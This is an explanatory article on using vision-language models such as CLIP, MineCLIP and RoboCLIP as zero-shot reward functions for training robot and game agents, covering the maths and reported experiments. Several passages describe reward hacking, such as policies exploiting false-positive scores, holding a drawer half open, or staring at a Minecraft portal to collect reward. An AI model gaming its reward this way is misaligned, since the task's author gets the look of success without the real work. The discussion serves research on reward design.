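# Vision-language models as zero-shot reward functions

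## What is a vision-language reward, and why use one?

A vision-language reward is a score for how well camera images of an agent match a written description of a task. The score is computed by a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text as input. A learning algorithm can use this score to train a robot or a simulated agent, so that engineers do not have to write a scoring formula for each task and people do not have to watch and rate each attempt.

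In a typical example from *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. A camera separate from the two that guide the robot records each attempt, which lasts 300 simulator steps. The reward model (the model that computes the reward) receives eight frames, spread evenly from the first step to the last, and the sentence "open the middle drawer". It outputs one number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the robot has finished the task by the last frame. The simulator counts the attempt as a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open, but the reward model has no access to that measurement.

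### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as camera images and the positions of its joints. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, picks an action. The action changes the world, and the agent receives a reward. One execution of the policy from start to finish is a rollout, also called an episode or a trajectory. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more likely.

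What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards in a rollout with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. In the drawer task the policy makes 75 decisions per rollout, each covering four simulator steps, and Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.999. A reward that arrives at the last decision then keeps about 93 percent of its weight when the algorithm evaluates the first. With γ at 0.9 it would keep about 0.04 percent, and would have almost no effect on how the algorithm evaluates the arm's first moves.

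In the standard mathematics the reward depends on the state of the world, meaning everything that is true of it at that moment, including the exact position of the drawer. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, put a model in its place:

R(s) = VLM(l, ψ(s))

Here s is the state, ψ(s) is a picture of it and l is the sentence that describes the task. Because the reward is computed from the picture instead of the state, two different states that look the same get the same reward. This can happen when the gripper hides the front of the drawer.

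### Why rewards are hard to come by

For a drawer in a simulator, the reward takes one line of code because the program stores the drawer's position. That position isn't directly available for a drawer in a real kitchen. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) describes the two usual ways to get a reward on real robots: people label rollouts by hand, or engineers write a reward function and tune it through long trial and error. Such tuning is also common for self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed published work in that field, and all eight teams that explained in correspondence how they had arrived at their reward said they had adjusted it by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

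Some tasks are hard to reward with a formula, even in simulation. The simulated humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues used comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of the body's centre of mass, but it has none for kneeling, doing the splits or sitting in the lotus position. Most people can recognise the lotus position but would struggle to describe it in joint angles. A formula that looks sensible can also reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping its gripper close to a drawer handle can earn that reward by hovering there without opening the drawer.

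Having a person judge the rollouts avoids the formula but takes a long time. A single training run in the drawer experiments has 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, or 5,040 rollouts. At half a minute per video, a person would need 42 hours to watch one run on one task.

With a vision-language reward, a person only has to write a sentence describing each task. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, a post for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, give this as the method's main attraction. They are also interested in it as a toy model of schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another, though they would not rely on the basic scheme alone to align powerful AI systems.

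### Contrastive and generative models

Two families of vision-language model supply these rewards, and they differ in what they put out.

A contrastive model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model outputs only these vectors and doesn't generate text. The reward is a measure of how closely the camera image's vector aligns with the task sentence's vector. Captions mostly name what a picture contains, and nothing in this training ties the reward to how much of a task has been completed. The survey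 *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such scores as a semantic prior (a rough indication of meaning) and not as a calibrated measure of progress.

A generative model takes images and text as input and writes text. Its developers first train it on internet-scale data to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and then tune it on human feedback so that its answers suit its users. One can get a numerical reward by asking the model to write a score. Because its raw output is a probability for every possible next token, one can also ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of the word "True". Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, suspect that tuning on human feedback makes models reluctant to contradict a prompt, so that a request to score "a robot opening the drawer" biases the score towards an open drawer.

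*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a hybrid approach. It starts from a generative model, adds small networks that turn the model's internal activations directly into numbers, and trains the whole system on robot videos. The resulting model produced the drawer scores described above.

### Success, progress and value

"How well is the robot doing?" can mean several things. Suppose the middle drawer starts shut and the robot opens it. The table shows four moments from that rollout. The "value" column gives the chance that this particular policy will finish the task from each moment on, using numbers invented for the example.

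| Moment | Success | Progress | Value | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest, drawer shut | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper on the handle, drawer still shut | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer 27 mm open | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Drawer 54 mm open, rollout about to end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

Success is a yes or a no, and a model that gives this verdict is a success detector.

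Progress is how far the task has advanced. The table uses the measure of Luo and colleagues, the drawer's opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1, which gives no credit for a firm grip on the handle. Other measures do give credit for this. Liang and colleagues label frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames as t/T, so a grasp that comes 40 percent of the way through the video counts as 0.4. The reward model of Lee and colleagues gives the final state a whole-number grade. In its rubric, reprinted in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), 1 means no change relevant to the goal and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. A rollout that stopped at 27 mm could get a 2 or a 3. Any progress score depends partly on convention, so two models can score a half-open drawer differently even if both are right about how far it is open.

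A single image may not be enough to judge progress either, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A picture of an open upper drawer is complete success under one instruction and no progress under another. When a robot has to put away several objects, the first pick and the second can look nearly identical even though they are different stages of the task.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. Value depends on the policy, so a state with the gripper already on the handle is worth more under a skilled policy, which is almost sure to finish, than under a clumsy one. (The table assumes a reward of 1 for success at the end of the rollout and ignores the discount.) Progress and value are still closely related. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and the policy is optimal, the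 value of a state is the discount factor γ raised to the number of steps left, which rises as the goal gets nearer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, use this link to treat a score for following instructions as an estimate of value.

The last two columns concern when the reward arrives. Huang and colleagues define a sparse reward as 1 when the agent reaches a goal state and 0 everywhere else. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from. A policy that never opens the drawer gets 0 every time, so the algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from random movement. Even after a success, it has to work out from a single number which of the 75 decisions helped. A dense reward gives feedback along the way. In the version that Luo and colleagues use as one of their controls, the reward for each decision is the change in progress since the last one, which is negative if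 the drawer slides back. Before discounting, these rewards add up to final progress minus initial progress, however long the robot takes.

The reward at each step can also be the level of progress instead of the increase, but this changes the incentives. A robot that holds the drawer half open for 60 decisions collects 30 points without opening it any further. If the rollout stops at success, holding the drawer just short of 54 mm can give more total reward than finishing.

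A reward's timing and the information it carries can vary separately. Lee and colleagues use a one-to-five grade that comes only at the end of the rollout, like a sparse reward, but still distinguishes a half-open drawer from a shut one.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In machine learning, "zero-shot" means using a model on a task without first training it on examples of that task. Papers on robot rewards use the word in two senses.

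The strict sense of "zero-shot" excludes any robot training. Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP unmodified. Memmel and colleagues prompt general-purpose models with no robot-specific training, so they can swap in a newer model when one appears. In the looser sense, the model has been trained on robots but not on the task or scene at hand. Liang and colleagues describe their model as detecting failures zero-shot, and they trained it on about a million trajectories, most of them of robots, from 21 robot types. Both uses are legitimate, but a good result in the looser sense shows that robot training carries over to new tasks and is little evidence of what a model learned from ordinary pictures and text.

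Even the strict sense of "zero-shot" is hard to verify with a commercial model. Researchers can vouch that they did not train the model on robot data themselves, but they usually cannot rule out that the developer's training set included robot videos.

In either sense the word applies to the reward model only. The policy still practises the task, often thousands of times.

### False positives and false negatives

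Huang and colleagues define a false positive as a reward for a trajectory that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative as a missing reward for one that does. In the drawer task, the model gives a false positive if it returns a high score for "open the middle drawer" when the robot opens the upper drawer. It gives a false negative if the robot opens the middle drawer but the score stays low because the robot's arm blocks the camera's view.

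With graded rewards, whether a score is a false positive depends on what the score means. A score of 0.5 for a drawer that is 27 mm open would be a false positive if it meant success, but it is exactly right if it means progress. Huang and colleagues also give a definition based on value, which handles graded rewards better. It counts an estimate as a false positive when the estimate exceeds the value that the best possible policy could achieve from that state. For progress scores, the natural equivalent is a score above the true progress, and the size of the error also matters.

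False positives are also dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them, getting a high reward without doing what the task's author intended. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen because the learning algorithm searches for high rewards without distinguishing correct ones from mistaken ones.

### From similarity scores to judges

The first vision-language rewards, in 2022 and 2023, were mostly based on image-text similarity. Early methods needed either elaborate procedures to get a usable reward from CLIP or extensive fine-tuning of another model. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues argued that simply comparing the image with a sentence would work if the model was large enough. Around the same time, systems such as VIP and LIV learned from video how to measure distance to the goal, and a group led by Yuqing Du trained a vision-language model to detect success.

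From 2024, researchers increasingly used generative models as judges. RL-VLM-F prompted a model to compare pairs of images and choose the one closer to the goal. GVL shuffled the frames of a video and prompted a model to estimate the progress shown in each. In early 2026, TOPReward used the probability that the model assigned to the word "True" instead of a written answer.

In the same months, researchers introduced general-purpose reward models fine-tuned on robot data, including Lee and colleagues in January and Liang and colleagues in March. Lee and colleagues said that general models were not yet reliable enough to train robots with. They also said that the large robot datasets consisted mostly of successes, so they had to create failures, for instance by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil. The field has not settled on fine-tuning with robot data. In November 2026 Memmel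 and colleagues returned to models without robot training, using a prompt that has the model describe what happened in the video before scoring the description against the task.

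## How is the similarity between an image and a sentence turned into a reward?

Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the camera image and its vector for the task sentence as the reward:

R(s) = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

Here x is the vector for the picture of state s, and g is the vector for the sentence. The dot product g · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths ‖g‖ and ‖x‖ gives the cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formulas below use vectors of length 1, for which the cosine is g · x. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the same formula for goals that are pictures, with g coming from the image network.

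Rocamonde and colleagues used the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train the simulated humanoid to kneel. The policy gets a score at each of the 100 steps in an episode, so it does best when the humanoid kneels early and stays down.

### Scoring in batches

A training run for the humanoid lasts 10 million steps, and CLIP has to encode an image from each one. Rocamonde and colleagues make this practical by separating acting from scoring. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns from a replay buffer (a store of past steps), so it doesn't need the reward when the policy acts.

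The program encodes the task sentence once, at the start. As the policy acts, each step goes into a waiting list without a reward. When the list holds 3,200 steps, or 32 episodes, CLIP encodes all their images together and the program computes a cosine for each. The steps then move to the replay buffer with their rewards, and the algorithm uses them to update the policy. *VLM-RL* (2024), a method for training simulated self-driving cars, works similarly. At intervals, CLIP scores a batch of stored images and the program overwrites their rewards in the buffer.

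### Why the scores are so close together

A cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, but in practice CLIP's values fall in a small part of that range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to grade image captions and never saw a negative value. Their scores ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1.

Maggio and Carlone (2025), in *Bayesian Fields*, measured the spread more closely. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, images had a mean cosine of 0.243 with their own captions and 0.092 with the wrong ones. These photographs show varied scenes, which makes wrong captions easy to spot. When the images all came from a single apartment, the mean for mismatched pairs rose to 0.20, with a standard deviation of only 0.015. A reinforcement learning agent likewise sees one scene over and over, and the score has to separate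 a kneeling robot from a crouching one by a few hundredths at most.

The way CLIP learns explains much of this. For each image in a training batch (32,768 pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP), the model converts the similarities to all the captions into probabilities with a formula known as a softmax:

P(caption i) = exp(aᵢ/τ) / [exp(a₁/τ) + exp(a₂/τ) + …]

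where aᵢ is the cosine between the image and caption i. Training raises the probability of the right caption, and does the same in the other direction for each caption and the images. The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula reacts to small differences. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, note that CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01 during training. At 0.01, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's comes out about 148 times as probable. The model can therefore do its training task very well with cosines that differ by hundredths. Adding the same amount to every cosine also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so nothing in this formula pushes the right caption's cosine towards 1.

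*Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in completely separate regions, each a narrow cone. *ReCAST* (2026), which uses CLIP-style scores to train image generators, attributes the clustering of the cosines in a narrow positive band to these cones.

Researchers have disagreed about where the gap comes from. *Mind the Gap* traced it to the two networks' random starting weights, which separate the vectors before training begins, and found that training preserves the separation. Mager and colleagues tested this by giving two image networks identical starting weights and training them to match altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors overlapped perfectly at the start, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated almost immediately. This is fairly direct evidence that the training formula can create a gap even when the starting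 weights don't, although the experiment used small networks and no text.

A reward can still work when its values span a narrow range. If every episode has the same length, doubling all the rewards or adding 0.2 to each doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if episodes can end early, adding a constant can change the ranking. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues removed that rule because, with it, any positive reward would teach the agent to keep the pole up, whatever the task sentence was. Noise can also easily hide small differences in reward, and Maggio and Carlone found that the cosine similarity for the same object changes with the camera's angle and distance.

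### Goal-baseline regularisation

Much of what CLIP encodes about a picture of a kneeling humanoid has nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor, the colours and the fact that the figure is a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues try to remove this with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For all the humanoid tasks it is "a humanoid robot". Let b be its vector, and draw the straight line through b and g. Let p be the point on that line closest to the image vector x. The regularised reward is

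R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)x − g‖²

with a strength α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the point p drops out, and because x and g have length 1,

R = 1 − ½ ‖x − g‖² = 1 − ½ (1 + 1 − 2 g · x) = g · x

which is the plain cosine again. For other strengths it helps to split the distance from x to g into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

R = 1 − ½ [ ‖p − g‖² + (1 − α)² ‖x − p‖² ]

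The term ‖x − p‖² holds everything about the picture that doesn't lie along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". At α = 0.5 it counts for a quarter of its original weight, and at α = 1 it disappears. All that remains is how far along the line the picture falls. If t is 0 at the baseline sentence and 1 at the goal sentence, that position works out as

t = ½ + (g · x − b · x) / (2 − 2 g · b)

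At full strength, the reward depends only on how much better the image fits the goal sentence than the baseline sentence, so anything that raises both similarities equally has no effect on it.

In an example with invented numbers, the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. In one picture the robot kneels, as the goal describes, but is hard to make out, and the cosines are 0.25 with the goal and 0.23 with the baseline. In another it stands in plain view, and the cosines are 0.26 and 0.27. If the reward is just the cosine with the goal, the standing picture scores higher, by 0.26 to 0.25. After projection onto the line from the baseline to the goal, the kneeling picture is at t = 0.6 and the standing one at t = 0.45. Their rewards are 0.984 and 0.970, so the kneeling picture now correctly scores higher.

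Rocamonde and colleagues don't recommend full-strength regularisation (α = 1), since the difference between two sentences may not capture everything that matters about a pose. They tune α instead, and found most intermediate values better than either 0 or 1. On the kneeling task, regularisation brought the scores closer to human labels, with the largest gains for the smaller CLIP models. It didn't help with the three poses the humanoid had failed to learn with the plain cosine, and strengths above 0.2 made those worse. Regularisation looks useful for correcting a weak model, but it can't add a distinction that the model doesn't encode.

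*VLM-RL* also uses two sentences, but the second describes something to avoid. The score is half the similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" minus half the similarity to "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The program clips this score to between −0.03 and 0, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. An image therefore gets the maximum score if it matches the good sentence at least as well as the bad one. The score sets a target speed for the car. The final reward also uses the car's measured speed, heading and position in the lane, because the *VLM-RL* team thinks CLIP captures the rough meaning of a scene but often misses fine detail.

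### A yes-or-no reward from competing goals

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, wanted a sparse reward. Putting a cut-off directly on the cosine would be awkward, because a good cosine for one sentence may be a poor one for another. Instead they compare the goal with other goals, using the same softmax that CLIP uses in training and in classifying images:

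p = exp(g · x/τ) / Σ exp(g′ · x/τ)

The sum runs over the goal and a set of other goals g′. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β. The CLIP model was not trained on the tasks.

One of the test environments is a simulated Android phone on which the agent must open a named app. Suppose the goal is the Clock app, the competing goals are Calculator and Calendar, and the threshold is 0.8. The similarities in the table are invented.

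| Picture | Clock | Calculator | Calendar | τ | Probability of Clock | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock open | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Clock open, slightly weaker match | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Clock open, higher temperature | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Home screen, no app open | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 |

For the top row, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 1 / 1.185 = 0.84. If one similarity drops by just 0.01, the probability falls to 0.67, below the threshold. At a temperature of 0.1, the differences barely affect the softmax, and the probability is close to the one in three of a random guess.

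As the home screen shows, this design cannot represent the case where none of the listed goals fits, because their probabilities must add up to 1. A picture that matches all three sentences badly can still pass if it matches one slightly better than the others. Adding a sentence for the home screen would fix this case, but someone has to anticipate it.

The list also affects how hard the threshold is to reach. With one competitor and a temperature of 0.01, the goal must lead by 0.014 to reach a threshold of 0.8. With 50 competitors that all score the same, it must lead by 0.053, which is a lot on CLIP's scale. If the list contains a near-duplicate of the goal, the two split the probability and neither can get past 0.5.

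Baumli and colleagues draw the competing goals at random from the tasks known to be possible in the environment, then keep them fixed throughout training. If they drew new ones each time, the same screen could earn a reward at one moment and none at the next. The episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, so the agent has no incentive to stay near the goal and collect more reward. But a false positive also earns the full reward, and it ends the episode before the agent can do the real task.

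### What a still image can show

The methods so far score one image at a time, which works much better for goals that can be recognized from a single frame. One frame can show that a robot is sitting in the lotus position, but not whether it is opening or closing a half-open drawer. Rocamonde and colleagues kept to tasks that consist of reaching a certain state, because these are the easiest to specify with a model that processes single images, and they named video as the next step.

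CLIP was trained on captions, which are seldom instructions. Baumli and colleagues suspect this is why a description of the finished screen worked better as a prompt than an instruction with the verb "open".

Even when the goal is an end state and the similarity score peaks there, the score may not rise along the way, so it can give an agent almost no guidance from a bad starting point. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, 2025) tested SigLIP2, a newer contrastive model, on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. They collected random and clumsy rollouts, took 10,000 pairs of moments for each task and checked whether the moment with the higher ground-truth reward was also more similar to the task sentence. Without any robot training, the model got 46.85 percent of the pairs right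 on average, slightly worse than chance.

### Scoring a clip with MineCLIP

Video models can take movement into account. MineCLIP, which *MineDojo* (2022) introduced for the computer game Minecraft, compares a sentence with the latest 16 frames of the agent's view. CLIP's image network encodes each frame, and another component combines the 16 vectors into one. The *MineDojo* team started from CLIP's weights and trained the system on 640,000 short YouTube clips of Minecraft, each paired with the words spoken at the time. MineCLIP is therefore zero-shot only in the looser sense that the team did not train it further for particular tasks.

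The team built two versions. One averages the frame vectors, which throws away their order, so that a clip played backwards gets exactly the same score. The other uses a small transformer, a network that can take the order into account. Agents trained with the order-sensitive version killed a cow in 83.5 percent of attempts, against none with the averaging version, although averaging did better against zombies. (For both tasks the agent also got a reward from the game itself for succeeding.)

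To get a reward, the team applies a softmax over the goal and some competing sentences, as Baumli and colleagues did a year later, but keeps the probability instead of cutting it down to a yes or no:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

P is the goal's probability and N is the number of sentences, so 1/N is the probability from random guessing. If the goal is "shear a sheep" and the other sentences are "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow", N is 4. A probability of 0.7 then gives a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.25 or less gives no reward.

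This worked well for animals and monsters, which move around. With stationary objects, such as a portal, the agent could learn to stand and stare at the object without going any closer, since it was rewarded at every step for keeping the object in view. For these tasks, the team instead used the change in probability from one step to the next as the reward, so that the agent got nothing for staring.

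*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which also trains Minecraft agents with MineCLIP, handles repeated rewards differently. It averages the raw score over 50 steps, subtracts a floor of 21 and multiplies the result by 0.005. The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new high for the episode. A smoothed score of 25 would give a reward of 0.02 to guide the agent towards the item, compared with a reward of 1 for obtaining it.

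MineCLIP scores a window of 16 frames at every step, 15 of which were in the previous window. Because it encodes frames separately before combining them, the program can store each frame's vector and encode only the new frame.

### Scoring a whole episode with RoboCLIP

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores the entire episode at once. It records 128 frames, keeps 32 and passes them to S3D, a video model trained on HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos of people doing everyday activities. HowTo100M contains no robot manipulation, so RoboCLIP is zero-shot in the strict sense. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the agent receives the dot product of the video vector and the vector for a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer". A video of the task can replace the sentence, even one of a human in an ordinary kitchen.

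Because the model processes the whole episode, it can in principle distinguish closing a drawer from opening it. Before training any agents, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether S3D could give meaningful scores to videos of a simulated robot. They took ten videos of each task, with varying amounts of ground-truth reward, and scored them against the sentences for all the tasks. For each task, the scores followed the true reward most closely when the sentence described that task.

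The drawback is that the agent gets only one reward for 128 steps. The reward is also hard to interpret because Sontakke and colleagues don't divide by the lengths of the vectors, so a longer video vector gives a larger reward at the same angle. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* tested the method and found that the rewards for different successful videos of the same task differed by up to a factor of a thousand.

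That team needed rewards between 0 and 1 for its learning algorithm, so it calibrated the scores separately for each task. It took every possible 32-frame clip from three demonstrations, computed the dot product of each clip with the target demonstration, and mapped the 5th percentile of the results to 0 and the 95th to 1. Scores between those percentiles keep their order. The calibration also requires someone to record successful demonstrations of every task, which is part of the work that writing the reward as a sentence was supposed to avoid.

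## What have agents learned from image-text similarity?

Researchers first tried to use CLIP as a reward for robots in 2022, and goals written as text worked poorly. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) began by testing whether CLIP could find images in which a goal had been achieved. The images came from recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen as it turned stove knobs and opened cabinets and a microwave, with enough noise in its movements that many attempts failed. CLIP ranked the images by how well they matched a goal, and the team counted how many of the top 25 showed the goal achieved.

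When the goal was a picture from the same kitchen, 90.8 percent of the top images were correct. The figure was 60.7 percent for pictures from the internet, such as a photo of someone else's open microwave, and 9.8 percent for written descriptions, slightly below the 11.4 percent expected from random picking. Each of these searches covered recordings of a single task. When the search covered the recordings of all the tasks together, none of the top images were correct for written descriptions, compared with 37 percent for internet pictures.

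Cui and colleagues also trained policies on stored rollouts, using the similarity as the reward. The policies reached 90.8 percent of an expert's return, compared with 80.7 percent for policies that copied the recorded actions. But the goals in this experiment were internet pictures the team selected for their high similarity, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn from a goal given as a sentence.

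In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained agents from text. A reward from unmodified CLIP was enough for a double inverted pendulum, in which a moving cart has to balance two hinged rods. The agent did slightly better than one trained on the environment's own reward, a difference the team attributed to chance. The same kind of reward failed on all three robot-arm tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking two blocks, and placing one block to the right of another.

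CLIP could tell which objects were in an image but was unreliable about how they were arranged. In one sequence of images, for example, a blue object approached a yellow one. The similarity to a sentence about the two being close together rose at first, then dropped in the image where they were closest.

To fix this, Mahmoudieh and colleagues generated captions about positions and trained CLIP on them:

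1. They collected images of the arm and blocks in random arrangements.
2. For each object's name, they computed a heatmap of the parts of the image that CLIP associated with it, and took the peak as the object's position.
3. Simple rules turned the positions into captions. If the yellow block's horizontal coordinate was larger than the red block's, for example, the caption said that it was on the right of the red block.
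4. They trained the model to match these captions to their images. The reward was 1 if the goal sentence matched the current image better than a set of wrong sentences, and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, agents learned all three tasks about as well as agents rewarded from the simulator's exact object positions. The method needs no human labels, but someone has to write a rule for each spatial relation (the team wrote nine) and choose a camera angle from which the rule works. The rules also don't cover an object's state, such as whether a door is closed.

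### Minecraft

*MineDojo* had far more data for adapting CLIP. It trained agents on eight Minecraft tasks whose success the game could check, adding the MineCLIP score to the success reward to guide them. The table compares the order-sensitive version of MineCLIP with a reward written by hand from the game's internal state, and with the success reward alone. Each figure is the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs.

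| Task | MineCLIP plus success reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

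MineCLIP clearly helped, since agents with only the success reward hardly ever succeeded at most tasks. *MineDojo* also describes it as comparable to the hand-written rewards, because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). This is weak support because the test could easily have missed a real difference, with only eight tasks and results that varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for milking a cow was 37 points). On the two sheep tasks, the gap between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards is large.

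Agents trained with ordinary CLIP's reward scored zero on all eight tasks. On the spider task, agents given only the success reward succeeded almost half the time, so adding CLIP's reward made them worse. The team guesses that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones for CLIP to recognise.

On four other tasks, the game could not check success, and MineCLIP was the only reward. Agents dug a hole in 91.6 percent of attempts and laid a carpet in 97.6 percent, but found an ocean or a portal only about a third of the time. MineCLIP also determined which attempts counted as successes. Its labels had matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 recordings per task, but an agent that had learned to exploit a flaw in MineCLIP would still have been counted as successful.

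### The humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP without further training and gave their agents no success reward. They began with two standard tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. In MountainCar, the agent has to get a weak car up a hill by rocking it back and forth. Agents succeeded every time in both tasks with most strengths of goal-baseline regularisation, but MountainCar worked only after the team made the scenery more realistic.

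For the humanoid, the team wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and trained with the plain cosine similarity between image and sentence as the reward. It also changed the scene's colours and fixed the camera in place.

| Pose | What the rater looked for | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, knees on the floor facing out, feet facing in | 100% |
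| Standing up | Standing without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Splits | Side splits, legs stretched out on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing, hands at the base of the hips and not on the chest | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | One foot off the floor, in balance | 0% |
| Arms crossed | Standing, arms actually crossed and not just touching | 0% |

These percentages depend on how the team rated the episodes. A single author watched 100 episodes per pose and recorded whether the humanoid had held the pose for roughly 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps, even if it then fell over. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure was basic and possibly biased, and they published videos so that others could judge.

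All 100 episodes for a pose also came from a single policy. The team trained with four random seeds, saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps, and evaluated only the copy with the highest CLIP reward out of about 300. A score of 100 percent therefore means that that policy was reliable, but we can't infer from it how many of the four runs would have produced a good one.

The selection method has the advantage of using only the CLIP reward, so someone with no other measure of success could do the same. If a policy had got a high CLIP reward without kneeling, the team would have been most likely to pick that policy. For five poses, however, the policy with the highest reward was doing the task.

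The five successful poses change the outline of the whole body, while crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing. The team suspects that CLIP couldn't distinguish such small differences. That seems plausible, since a humanoid that is just standing already matches most of "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed". Standing on one leg may instead have failed because the simulated humanoid has round feet and might not be able to balance on one. The team didn't test either explanation, but further work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement.

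### A house and a phone

Baumli and colleagues trained policies that take the goal as an input, whereas the humanoid needed a separate policy for each task description. They trained the policies with only the yes-or-no reward from CLIP and tested them on goals held out from training.

One environment was Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, where the agent had to find a named object, lift it, or put it near another object. The other was the simulated Android phone, which the agent operated by touching and swiping the screen. Its task there was to open an app, either from a set of ten common ones or from those ten plus fifty less familiar ones.

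In every group of tasks, the ground-truth reward rose along with the CLIP reward. Baumli and colleagues attribute the steady gap between the two to CLIP's mistakes. But their graphs compare the CLIP reward during training with the ground-truth reward on held-out goals, so some of the gap could arise because the agent is worse at goals it hasn't practised.

The team saw no reward hacking, in which the true reward would have fallen while the CLIP reward kept rising. They limit this finding to the length of their training runs. It is still better evidence than the humanoid results, because a simulator measured success throughout training instead of a person judging videos.

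### RoboCLIP from a sentence and from a video

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP's text reward on three simulated robot-arm tasks from the standard Meta-World benchmark: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. They first trained each agent on the RoboCLIP reward alone, then continued with the true reward. Before the second stage, the agents could already do the tasks and earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained with two imitation-learning methods, GAIL and AIRL.

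GAIL and AIRL learn a reward from demonstrations and usually need many, but in this comparison they had only one. However, they had the exact positions of everything in the demonstration, which RoboCLIP's reward model lacked. The comparison shows that RoboCLIP makes better use of very little data, but not how it would compare with imitation from a normal number of demonstrations.

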